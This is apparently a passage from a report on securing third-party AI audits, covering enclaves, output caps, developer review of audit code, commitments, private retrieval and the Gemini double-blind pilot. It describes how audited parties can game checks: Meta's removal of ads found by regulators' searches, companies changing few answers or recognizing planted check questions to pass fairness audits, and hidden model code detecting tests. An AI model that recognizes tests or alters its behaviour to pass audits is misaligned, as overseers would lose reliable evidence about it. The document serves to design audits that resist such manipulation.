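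The health rules would need changes before an AI auditor could use them. Suppose a search finds the writers' books in four documents. Both OpenSAFELY and HBS would withhold that count. HBS would probably withhold a count of zero too, in which case the writers couldn't tell whether the search had found their books. Small counts are dangerous in health research because they may reveal information about individual patients. Published books don't need that protection, so an audit could reasonably set one minimum count for users and a different one, or none, for books.

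If the developer's staff check the output, the developer again sees the finding while still able to block it. Automatic rules avoid this as long as results that satisfy them go straight to the auditor.

### Pour Demain's access to model internals

Some audits need more than counts. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that auditors must look inside a model to find risks that its replies don't show. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell works, has since designed a way for auditors to do this without receiving the weights.

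The model runs in a secure enclave, and the auditor can use only a limited set of tools. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the auditor can record the model's internal activity, alter that activity to see how the replies change, and trace which parts of the model handle an input. The auditor can also measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Other software restricts and monitors everything that leaves the enclave.

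Output limits are essential because recordings of a model's internal activity are huge. In a model with 80 layers and 6,000 numbers per layer, a full recording for a single word takes up 960,000 bytes at two bytes per number, so a thousand-word prompt produces nearly a gigabyte. A cap of a few thousand bytes would prevent the export of such recordings, but a much higher cap could release enough data to help someone reconstruct parts of the model. It is probably sensible to analyze the recording inside the enclave and release only a summary, such as how often a detector recognized deception.

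The slowdown looks tolerable. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, report that Pour Demain found an enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by about a third when the auditor's tools were attached. Enclaves normally cause a slowdown of 5% to 7%. The tools force the machine to send its instructions one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange. Sending instructions this way is slow even without an enclave. In one set of timings, it raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds.

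If this works, the developer could read much less of the auditor's code, because code that can reach the model only through a fixed set of tools can't simply copy the weights. The developer would still have to decide which measurements may leave, and how many. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which describes what appears to be the same design, considers enclaves ready for use but says the layer of auditing tools still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain's timings show that an existing tool runs at a tolerable speed, but not how much a determined auditor could extract.

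### What still needs reading

Suppose the search for the three books runs in a sandbox with no network, on one dataset of 200,000 documents, and returns one whole number. At most 17.6 bits can leave the sandbox. Even if nobody has read the code, the sandbox and the output limit protect the weights and all but a tiny part of the training text.

A dishonest auditor could still use those bits to learn a different secret. Instead of counting the documents that contain the books, the program could return the share of the training text that is computer code, accurate to a thousandth of a percent. The sandbox, the scanner and the output cap would not stop this, because the result is an ordinary number produced by ordinary arithmetic. To rule it out, someone has to confirm that the program computes what the request describes. That person usually works for the developer, and will see from the program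 which books the auditor is looking for.

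## What the code tells the developer about the auditor's suspicions

A reviewer who reads audit code to check what it would leak or damage also learns about the auditor. In the book search, the three passages identify the authors who may have a claim. Other programs reveal more, sometimes even how the auditor came to suspect a problem.

### Clues in a short program

Imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot has told older people to stop taking prescribed medicine. The auditor asks to run this function on the developer's logs:

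```python
def medicine_replies(logs):
    logs = logs[logs["date"].between("2026-03-03", "2026-03-19")]
    logs = logs[logs["age_band"] == "65+"]
    logs = logs[logs["experiment"] == "brief_b"]
    hits = logs["reply"].str.contains("stop taking your tablets")
    return bool(hits.mean() > 0.002)
```

A reviewer who knows the company's products could draw a conclusion from every line:

| Part of the program | What the reviewer can infer |
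|---|---|
| March 3 to March 19 | The auditor thinks the problem began and ended on particular days |
| Age band "65+" | The auditor is worried about older users, perhaps because one complained |
| Experiment "brief_b" | The auditor knows the name of an internal test |
| "stop taking your tablets" | The auditor has probably seen a reply with these words |
| More than 0.002 | The auditor will accept up to two such replies per thousand |
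| A yes-or-no result | The auditor won't see how close the number came to the limit |

The auditor could have found the column names "age_band" and "experiment" in the mock asset, so their appearance in the code is not evidence of a leak. The name "brief_b" is stronger evidence, because the contents of a mock are fake. If the developer never published that name or put it in the mock, someone probably told the auditor, and that person may be an employee.

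The reviewer can also compare the request with the auditor's earlier ones. An auditor who searched all age groups in May and only people over 65 in June has probably found something in the May results for that older group.

A developer could put rough numbers on its guess about an informant. Say it starts out believing that there is a 5% chance that the auditor has a tip from inside the company. It thinks an auditor with a tip would send a request this specific one time in five, and an auditor without one would do so one time in 200. The request is then 40 times likelier if there is a tip. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio:

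(0.05 / 0.95) × 40 ≈ 2.1

Odds of 2.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 68%. Counting auditors gives the same answer. Of 4,000 auditors, 200 would have a tip, and 40 of those would send the request. Of the 3,800 without a tip, 19 would send it. So 40 of the 59 requests, or 68%, would come from auditors with a tip.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how auditors could protect a source. If auditors without tips sent such narrow requests one time in ten, an auditor with a tip would be only twice as likely to send one, and the probability that the auditor had a tip would rise from 5% to less than 10%. If an institute ran the same long list of searches on every developer's logs each quarter, any one search would reveal little about its suspicions.

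An auditor can also ask a broader question and narrow it down in private. The program could return a separate rate for each combination of four age bands, twelve months and three experiments. The reviewer wouldn't know which of the 144 rates mattered to the auditor. However, 144 rates reveal more about the developer than a single yes-or-no answer, so the developer has more reason to object. Monthly rates would also make a problem that lasted 17 days harder to see, because they would average it with unaffected days.

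### How a developer could use the clues

The developer's most direct response is to change the evidence. Suppose 50,000 logged replies match the auditor's dates, age band and experiment, which means the program returns "yes" if more than 100 of them contain the phrase. A developer that runs the code privately and finds 130 would need to reword only 30 replies to pass. Without the code, it wouldn't know which replies to change or how many would be enough.

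If the auditor is testing a model rather than searching logs, the developer could load a different model or add a filter that catches questions about medicine. It could also leave the evidence alone and use the time to prepare an explanation, which might be honest. It could look for the auditor's source by checking which employees had opened the files on "brief_b", or it could refuse the request.

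Editing logs to mislead an auditor is fraud and seriously risky for the company. Fixing the problem before the audit is safer and harder to criticize, because users benefit. But if the developer fixes only the cases it knows the auditor will examine, the audit will give a false picture of the rest. Meta did something close to this with scam advertisements.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the episode on December 31, 2025, in an article based on internal Meta documents and reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In 2024, scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, angered regulators in Japan. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. The company estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue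 by up to 4.8%, which would have been about $7.9 billion in 2024.

Meta's public Ad Library lets anyone search its ads by keyword. The company realized that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well it was dealing with scams. Its staff found the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to look for fraudulent ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists."

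Within a few months, the searches were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a legislator from the ruling party, told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the rules that Meta had feared.

Meta then used the method elsewhere. The full article, which Carrier Management (2025) also ran, reports that staff built keyword lists for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid the ads Meta had already blocked. Every new search now triggered another check of the ads it returned. Managers had proposed removing keyword search, but the company decided against it because regulators might object.

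Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because the company was removing them from its systems too. He said that staff check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform. He also denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation, and said that users' reports of scams had halved in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

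Stone is right that each deleted ad was gone. But the number of scam ads that a search finds indicates how many are on the platform only if the company doesn't treat the searched ads differently. Suppose 100,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. Deleting those 1,000 removes 1% of the scam ads but all of the ones that regulators' searches found.

It is less clear whether Japan held back because of the cleanup. The ministry responsible declined to comment, and Meta had also made a broader effort to remove scam ads. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) write that deleting the ads let Meta avoid a regulatory crackdown, which goes somewhat further than the article's evidence supports.

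European regulators have since found fault with Meta's handling of scams more generally. On December 3, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads or done enough to reduce it. The announcement does not mention the library searches. Meta can still reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

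A developer that reviews audit code sees the exact search and the pass mark in advance, whereas Meta had to work out the regulators' searches from the keywords that people in Japan were using.

### How few answers have to change

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a company gains from knowing what an auditor suspects. The company's model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a social media post may stay up. The auditor sends a batch of cases, the company returns its decisions, and the auditor compares how often two groups of people get a "yes". The difference between the two rates is the demographic parity gap. Because the company returns the decisions itself, it can give the auditor different decisions from the ones it gives its users.

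To catch a company doing this, the auditor needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this the auditor's prior and define it as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to see. For example, an auditor might have 1,000 cases with known correct decisions and consider a model believable if it gets at least 850 of them right. The auditor then checks whether the company's answers are fair and whether they are believable.

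The paper proves that a company which knows the auditor's prior can always pass both checks. Let F be the set of fair models and H the set of models that the auditor would believe. The company knows what counts as fair, so if it also knows H, it can pick a model that belongs to both sets and answer as that model would. Such a model must exist, because otherwise the auditor could have concluded that the company was unfair without an audit. The paper also assumes that the company's real model belongs to H, so that an honest company never looks dishonest.

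Developer review can reveal the auditor's prior, because the prior is often in the code. A program that rejects any model with fewer than 850 correct answers reveals the cutoff. If the program also contains the 1,000 cases and their correct decisions, the developer knows everything needed to construct a set of answers that passes.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors keep their priors private. Even then, a company can start with its real decisions and change as few as possible until the two groups receive equal results. Whether the auditor notices depends partly on the auditor's own cases. If the correct decisions in those cases favor neither group, the mathematical version of the test cannot catch the company, because making the answers fairer only moves them closer to what the auditor expects.

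In experiments with US census records and photographs of celebrities, the simulated company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set a stricter rule for believable answers and increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. The gap the company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four setups, where the model had to recognize whether a person was smiling. Good models mostly agree on this easy task, so false answers stand out. In the other three setups, the company could still hide some unfairness no matter how many cases the auditor used.

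Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues ask how many answers a company would have to change if it knew exactly which cases the auditor was using. If d is the true gap, ε the largest gap that the auditor will accept, and n the number of cases from the smaller group, the company must change at least

(d − ε) × n

answers, rounded up to a whole number. With 400 cases split evenly between two groups, n is 200, and hiding a disparity of 0.01 takes two changed answers. For instance, suppose the model says "yes" to 120 of 200 men and 108 of 200 women. The rates are 60% and 54%, and the auditor's limit is a gap of five percentage points. Changing two of the men's answers to "no" brings their rate down to 59%, and the company passes. If only 40 of the 400 cases were women, changing one woman's answer would be enough.

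Auditors can plant check questions to which they already know the true answer, perhaps because they earlier put the same question to the public version of the product. If the company changes m of N answers and the auditor plants k checks, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a check question. With two of 400 answers changed, five checks and q at 0.8, the chance is about 2%. With 50 checks it is about 18%. If the audit code contains a list of the check questions, the reviewer can recognize them all, q falls to zero, and so does the chance of catching the company. Godinot and colleagues propose to prevent this by having the company answer a much larger set of questions without learning which answers the auditor will use.

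Both papers present results for yes-or-no classifiers and fairness tests, and both assume that the company is willing to cheat. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' setup, the company receives every question before it answers any, which they describe as a worst case for the auditor. Audit code often gives a developer the same advantage.

The papers also assume that the company supplies the answers. A developer that runs audit code on its own server has even more control, since it can change the final result directly. In an enclave, the approved code collects the answers from the model, so the developer can't change them as they are collected. It would have to alter the model or the logs before loading them, and it can do that only if it reads the code first.

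### Committing before reading

The developer should therefore commit to its weights and logs before it reads the request. The auditor would send the code only after receiving the hashes, and the enclave would check the loaded files against them. In the medicine example, the developer could no longer reword even one reply.

The check gives the auditor little assurance on the developer's own server, because the developer could report the right hash and run the code on different files. In an enclave, the attestation also covers the software that computes the hash, so the auditor has good reason to trust the result.

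Auditors also have to avoid giving away their suspicions when they ask for the commitment. A request for a hash of the logs from March 3 to March 19 would reveal the dates. Hashing all logs every day, whether or not anyone had announced an audit, would be safer. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes. The developer would also have to keep the original logs, since a hash can expose a deletion but can't restore the deleted data.

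The two enclave tests put these steps in different orders. According to Trask and colleagues, both sides in the 2024 test approved the code while the model and the biology questions were still on their owners' servers. Either side could have swapped its file after reading the code, but neither had much reason to, because both files were public.

In the 2026 procedure, both sides upload their files before the review. This order is better as long as the auditor would notice if the developer replaced its model after the review began. But Trask and colleagues also let the two sides exchange mocks before uploading anything. A mock of the auditor's test could show the developer what kind of question to expect while it can still change its model.

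Another weakness of the Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite test was that Google owned the model and the cloud it ran on, and Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that relying on those services means an auditor must trust Google more. An auditor who worried that Google might swap the model would have wanted someone else to verify the attestation.

A commitment doesn't show that the committed model is the one the public uses. The developer could commit to a well-behaved model and give its users another, or switch models after the audit. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a company that switches models but keeps its answers to the auditor's questions the same, so repeating those questions wouldn't reveal the switch. They prove that if the company's models are flexible enough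 to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing the questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random.

Systems can also change during a study without anyone intending to cheat. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a study by Meta and outside scientists of whether Facebook's recommendations polarize people. The study drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently before it began and while it was under way.

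An auditor can compare the committed model with the public product by giving both the same inputs. This is easy for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, but a chatbot's replies vary, so small differences are weak evidence that the models differ. A chatbot's behavior also depends on instructions and filters that are separate from the weights. The developer should commit to those too, because otherwise it could add a medicine filter for the audit without changing the model's hash.

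Even if the developer has committed to everything, it still knows what the auditor was looking for. It can refuse the request, or approve it and prepare for the next audit by training its next model on questions about tablets. That training may help some users, but the model would look safer in a later test on the same subject than it is in general. Commitment also doesn't protect an informant. The auditor can do that only by keeping revealing details like "brief_b" out of any code the developer will read, even if this makes the search less precise.

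### Mistakes that a developer could correct

Auditors also benefit from letting the developer read their code. For instance, the medicine program has a bug: it counts every reply that contains "stop taking your tablets", which includes "Don't stop taking your tablets without asking your doctor." A chatbot that often gave this warning would wrongly fail the audit. The auditor might not find the bug by testing on the mock, but an engineer who had read a few hundred real replies about medicine would probably notice it quickly.

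The developer's staff may also know that the logs record an age only for users who chose to give one, or that a reply sent on the evening of March 2 in California is dated March 3. An auditor who overlooks such details can make a developer look better or worse than it is. An auditor who published a count as full of false matches as the RSV count in EleutherAI's demonstration would have to withdraw it.

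A developer that commits to its logs first can still point out mistakes, because it can read the code before the code runs. If the auditor suspects that a proposed correction would hide something, the enclave can run both versions on the same committed logs. In the medicine example, the original program might return "yes" and the corrected one "no". The auditor could then ask how many of the matching replies were warnings. There would be a few hundred matching replies at most, so a person could answer this by reading them.

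Sometimes the auditor should tell the developer about a problem right away. If a chatbot is still giving dangerous medical advice, people could get hurt while the two sides set up an enclave, and only the developer can stop it. The auditor can first ask for hashes of all the year's logs, then explain the problem as soon as the hashes arrive. The developer can then fix the chatbot that day, and the auditor can still find out how many people received the advice.

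## Keeping audit code hidden while showing that it is safe

The auditor in the medicine example would prefer that the developer never read "brief_b" or the phrase about tablets, but a developer won't run a program it knows nothing about. Tinfoil (2026), the company behind Pour Demain's enclave platform, describes an audit in which the auditor receives only the results of "an agreed-upon computation", though it is hard for a developer to agree to a computation without reading its code.

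A developer that can't read the auditor's code needs assurance that the program won't send anything out or do any damage while it runs, and that its result will reveal only what the developer agreed to reveal. A sandbox can enforce the first condition on any program. The second is much harder to guarantee because it depends on what the program computes, which the auditor wants to hide. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, also shows that no checker can decide for every possible program whether its results have a given property, so every proposed method involves a trade-off.

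### Moving the secrets into a private file

The simplest method is to leave the program readable and put everything revealing into a data file that only the enclave can open. The UK institute did this with its biology questions in the 2024 test. The medicine program could become:

```python
def share_above_limit(logs, private):
    for column, allowed in private["filters"].items():
        logs = logs[logs[column].isin(allowed)]
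    hits = logs["reply"].str.contains(private["phrase"])
    return bool(hits.mean() > private["limit"])
```

The reviewer can see that the auditor will filter the logs, search for a phrase and compare the share of matches with a limit. The file contains the dates, age band, experiment, phrase and limit.

This suits tests of a model's behavior, where the program is often a short loop that sends prompts to the model and scores the replies. The prompts contain nearly all of the secret information. If a second AI model scores the replies, its grading instructions can go into the file too.

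A developer that approves such a general program, however, also approves every file the auditor might load. A dishonest auditor could filter the logs down to one user and search for "divorce". The developer could insist that the visible code refuse to answer when fewer than 1,000 replies remain. But the auditor could still keep all the logs, set the limit for a "yes" to zero, and search for one person's name next to the name of an illness. A "yes" would mean that the words appear somewhere in the logs.

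The more the program's behavior depends on the file, the less a reviewer learns from reading the program. In the extreme case, the file contains another program, and the visible code just runs it.

### Hiding parts of the program

Allow-list redaction hides some of the code itself. In the version Trask and colleagues describe in *Double Blind Evals*, the auditor uploads the whole program to the enclave and marks the parts to hide. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The developer receives the visible parts and a certificate that the hidden ones passed, then approves or refuses as usual. Developers can hide parts of their model's code from the auditor in the same way.

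The argument for this starts from the fact that large programs are built from smaller functions, which can be broken down further until the pieces are too basic to be secret. For example, a model written in PyTorch, a public machine-learning library, is a long series of PyTorch operations such as adding two tables of numbers. Addition doesn't send anything over a network. If none of the operations in a program can send data out, no combination of them can either.

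That reasoning works for network traffic but not for what a result reveals. Looking up a record leaves the data inside the enclave, and the program is supposed to return a number, but together the two steps can give the auditor the record. For auditors, Trask and colleagues add the condition that approved functions must not leak the developer's intellectual property. But whether a function leaks depends on how the program uses it. Multiplication can help compute an average toxicity score or hide the word SECRET in the score's decimals.

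Redaction protects auditors better than it protects developers. When the developer hides model code, the auditor worries that the code will send the test prompts back to the developer. Blocking network access removes most of that risk if only the auditor receives the results. It doesn't show that the model is answering honestly, since the hidden code could recognize a test and make the model behave better. When the auditor hides code, the result goes to the auditor, who is the party the developer is worried about. The certificate can show that information leaves only through the result, but the developer still has to limit the result's size, and a dishonest auditor can still use a small result to answer a different question.

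The approved list also needs care, because a single entry that can run other code could make the whole list ineffective. Some functions accept another function as input and run it, and some file loaders run code stored in the file.

OpenMined's *CrypTen Integration into PySyft* describes an earlier restriction of this kind, an experimental feature called Jails that could run only operations from PyTorch and two privacy libraries. But GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) reports that PySyft up to version 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations and ran approved code without proper isolation. Developers using those versions relied heavily on a human reviewer to catch dangerous code, so hiding the code would have been unsafe.

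### What the visible part gives away

Even if the auditor hides all the working lines of the medicine program, the reviewer sees that it uses the chat logs and returns yes or no. The list of approved operations may reveal more, because the developer has to agree to it. A list with only date comparisons and text search suggests what kind of search the program will run. A long standard list, the same for every audit, would reveal less but would give a dishonest auditor more operations to misuse.

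The request also has to state a purpose, and stating it precisely reveals what the redaction was meant to hide. A vague purpose gives the developer a reason to refuse. Hiding the search also prevents the developer's staff from pointing out errors in it, such as that it wrongly counts "Don't stop taking your tablets" as a match.

A better division would be to hide only a test that the enclave applies to one record at a time, and to leave the counting visible:

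```python
def noisy_count(logs):
    total = 0
    for record in logs:
        total += hidden_test(record)    # must return 0 or 1
    return total + noise(epsilon=0.5)
```

The enclave would restart the hidden test for each record, so that the test couldn't carry over information from earlier ones, and would reject any answer other than 0 or 1. Adding or removing one record then changes the total by at most one, whatever the test does. The usual differential privacy noise for a count, which shifts it by two on average at this setting, therefore protects every record even if nobody has read the test. This noise would hardly matter in the medicine example, where the auditor wants to know whether the count is 130 or below 100. If one user can have many records, the enclave should apply the test to each user's records together.

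This design protects individuals but not a company secret that is itself an aggregate figure, such as the share of the training data that is computer code. The developer can protect such a secret only if it knows what the auditor is asking. If the auditor also needs to hide which figure it is asking for, no approved list or amount of noise will satisfy both parties.

### The Gemini pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google announced the first enclave test in which both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present it mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training. Two outside bodies tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI went first and Singapore's AI Safety Institute second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class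 AI model*. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's replies.

AVERI took its prompts from a reserve set in AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. The prompts were designed to elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, as well as hate speech and content about self-harm. Suppliers had written them under strict confidentiality, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

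The enclave ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 graphics chip. The model's uncompressed weights streamed into the enclave at startup. Google's own software ran the model and communicated through a channel that exists only inside the machine. A 0.10 version of PySyft handled the submissions and approvals. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its staff then judged.

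That last step differs from the general design, in which the enclave scores the replies and releases only totals. AVERI's staff did the judging, so the enclave probably had little secret grading code to protect. Google also risked little by releasing full replies from a commercial model. So the pilot is good evidence that an auditor can keep prompts private while testing a real product, but weak evidence that a developer would approve hidden audit code. Trask and colleagues' list of the pilot's software doesn't include syft-restrict.

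They acknowledge that neither an inspection nor the approved list covered all of Google's proprietary code, which in principle could have mishandled the prompts.

The operating system was also hard to verify. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders can't produce an identical copy for comparison. Because Google's services also verified the attestation, AVERI was relying on Google for the model, the cloud, the operating system and the proof that all of them were as described.

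This is still better than sending prompts through Google's ordinary interface, because encryption inside the enclave makes an accidental leak much less likely. But an auditor who suspected Google of deliberate cheating would have less reason to feel safe.

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but the report doesn't give scores, the number of prompts, the running time or how much code each side hid. Its figure for the enclave's slowdown, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than from the pilot. According to OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons also published their own accounts.

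Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing power. They want the process to be as simple as checking for the padlock icon in a web browser. The largest models are another problem because they don't fit on one machine and would need many enclaves connected by encrypted links.

### Hiding which answers count

In Godinot and colleagues' protocol, the developer answers a large set of questions. The auditor secretly collects some of the answers and analyzes them on its own computer, so the developer has no audit code to review.

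First, the two sides agree on a candidate set, such as 2,000 loan applications. The company runs its model on all of them, stores the answers and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that commits the company to those answers. The auditor then picks 400 cases at random and retrieves their answers through private information retrieval, which hides from the database's owner which entries are looked up. Finally, the auditor calculates the gap between the two groups and decides whether the company passes.

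A tiny example shows how the retrieval works. Say the company has stored four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted so that the company can't read it. The company multiplies each answer by the number in the same position and adds up the products:

(1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1

The encryption lets the company compute this sum without decrypting anything. Only the auditor can read the total, which is the third answer. The company can't tell which answer the auditor wanted because it used all four in the same way. In the version that Godinot and colleagues use, the auditor can also check each reply against the digest, which stops the company from changing its answers during the audit.

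Retrieval from a small database is fast. A 128-kilobyte database can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and each lookup takes about a millisecond and transfers 8 kilobytes, so collecting 400 answers would take less than half a second. One lookup in an 8-gigabyte database takes 3.6 seconds. These times exclude setup and running the model on every candidate.

Without the protocol, a company that knows the auditor's cases has to change only (d − ε) × n answers, where d is the true gap, ε the largest gap the auditor will accept and n the number of cases from the smaller group. Godinot and colleagues prove a corresponding result for hidden cases. If N is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, the company can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

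(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers, rounded up. The square root allows for luck. The company doesn't know which cases the auditor will draw, so it has to make the whole candidate set fairer than the limit requires.

If the auditor uses 400 of 2,000 candidates, with equal groups and δ at 5%, the square root is 0.21. To hide a disparity of 0.01, the company would change 220 answers instead of two.

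That comparison makes the protocol look better than it should. The company can't reduce a gap below zero, so the calculation applies only if the auditor tolerates a gap of at least 21 percentage points. The proof also shows only that the number of changes given by the formula is enough, and fewer might work, although Godinot and colleagues describe the formula as a lower bound on the effort needed.

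A more realistic case is the earlier model that says "yes" to 60% of men and 54% of women, with a limit of five points, where two changed answers were enough for a company that knew the cases. If the auditor instead secretly draws 200 men and 200 women from 2,000 candidates, the chances are roughly these:

| Answers changed among the 2,000 | Remaining gap | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points | 43% |
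| 10 | 5 points | 51% |
| 60 | 0 points | 76% |

If the cases are hidden, the company can't be certain of the result. But the last row also shows that a perfectly fair company would fail about one time in four, because 400 cases are too few to measure a five-point gap reliably. With ten times as many cases and candidates, a fair company would almost always pass, and a company with a six-point gap would pass about a quarter of the time.

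The larger set doesn't by itself make cheating easier to detect. Ten changes among 2,000 answers are the same share as two among 400, so planted check questions are equally likely to expose either. Detection improves if the company changes extra answers to be safe. With 50 check questions, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognized, the auditor would catch the company 18% of the time if it changed ten answers and 70% of the time if it changed 60.

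Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol on seven combinations of dataset and protected group, with a simulated company that wanted to hide half of its gap. The chance of catching the company roughly doubled. It rose from 68% to 90% with 50 check questions for race in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal risk scores. It rose from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in a collection of social media posts, where the smaller group made up 8%.

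The doubling follows largely from the researchers' assumption that a company unable to reach the formula's target would remove the whole gap, which means changing twice the share of answers needed to remove half. The company couldn't reach the target in any of the seven cases because the square root was larger than the limit. A company willing to accept some risk would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

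The protocol can't search logs for something unexpected, since both sides have to list the questions in advance. The list can also reveal the audit's topic to the company, for example if all 2,000 questions are about medicines. To hide the topic, the auditor would have to add many questions about other subjects.

However, the three writers' question would fit quite well. The company could record whether its training data contains each of 100,000 books, and the writers could look up their own titles without the company learning which titles they looked up. Because the company would do the search itself, the writers would want to include some books they already knew were in the data as a check.

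A company would no longer need to see any list if it could run its model on encrypted questions. Godinot and colleagues consider this the stronger protection, but running a model this way takes substantial computation, and many models would need changes first.

### Letting a regulator read the code

Another way to keep audit code from the developer is to show it to a regulator instead. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the auditor and a regulator agree on the code and the test data, and the developer sees neither.

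An enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The auditor uses the key to encrypt the code and data it sends to the enclave, and the developer does the same with the model. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox and produces a single overall result. It then signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the statement in a public log. The developer learns its score at the same time as everyone else, so it can't suppress a bad one. If the auditor releases the code years later, anyone can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

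The system can also show whether the public is using the model that the auditor tested, which commitments alone cannot do. If the developer also runs its public service in an enclave, the enclave can check the model's hash against the log before answering. Each user can then receive a signed statement linking the reply to the audited model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which did not support graphics chips. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in a small version compressed to fit, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The tests covered general knowledge, summarizing and toxic replies. Speed and price are per token, which is a word or part of a word:

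| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but its own prices imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Both figures are now largely outdated, because enclaves with graphics chips normally slow a model by only a few percent.

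Compression matters more. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, although the two setups also differed in other ways. The enclave can certify that the developer made the compressed model from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike, so an audit of the compressed model may mislead people who use the uncompressed one.

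In this system, the developer depends on the sandbox and on the regulator's review of the code. The sandbox and the single result rule out theft of the weights. But if the regulator misses a bug or an improper question, the developer cannot object before the score is public. The system suits fixed benchmarks best, because a regulator can study one program carefully and use it on every company. The regulator would have to review new code for each search written for one company's logs.

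### Proofs about hidden code

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. An auditor could use one to keep the code hidden from everybody. The auditor would send the developer a hash of the program and a proof that the program with that hash obeys an agreed rule. The enclave would then run only a program with that hash.

Schnabl et al. and Godinot et al. survey proofs about the developer's model rather than the auditor's code. Some show, for example, that a company trained its model fairly, and others show that a particular model produced a particular output. According to Schnabl et al., proofs of a model's output are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. A proof about a short audit program could take much less computation, because it would only have to cover a check of the program's text, not a run of the model.

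Such a proof would do roughly the same job as syft-restrict, but the developer would trust mathematics for the check rather than the enclave and its manufacturer. If the program will run in an enclave anyway, the developer already has to trust the manufacturer, so the proof adds little assurance.

A proof also shows only that the code follows the rule the two sides wrote down. A computer can check rules such as "calls only approved functions" and "returns a single yes or no." It could check "doesn't ask about our trade secrets" only if the developer listed the secrets precisely enough for software to recognize a question about them, and few developers would want to give an auditor that list.

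### Forbidding the developer to look

The copyright suits offer a legal alternative. Under the rules for inspecting Anthropic's training data, the writers' experts could write searches on the spot, and Anthropic's lawyers could not read the experts' notes. The offline computer and the controls on the room provided most of the company's protection.

This gives the searcher more freedom than any of the technical methods, since each search can follow up on what the last one found. It also gives the company a good reason not to insist on reading the code, because a program can't send data out of a computer that has no network connection.

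The company can still learn a lot from what the experts have to ask for. A request for a tool that matches slightly altered text suggests that they expect to find altered copies. When they asked for printed extracts, Anthropic could see which passages interested them.

A rule against reading notes also doesn't cover the programs, saved results and lists of past commands that a search may leave on the computer, which its owner usually maintains. Someone could break a confidentiality rule without leaving a trace, so an auditor would want the computer wiped after each visit while the auditor's own staff watch.

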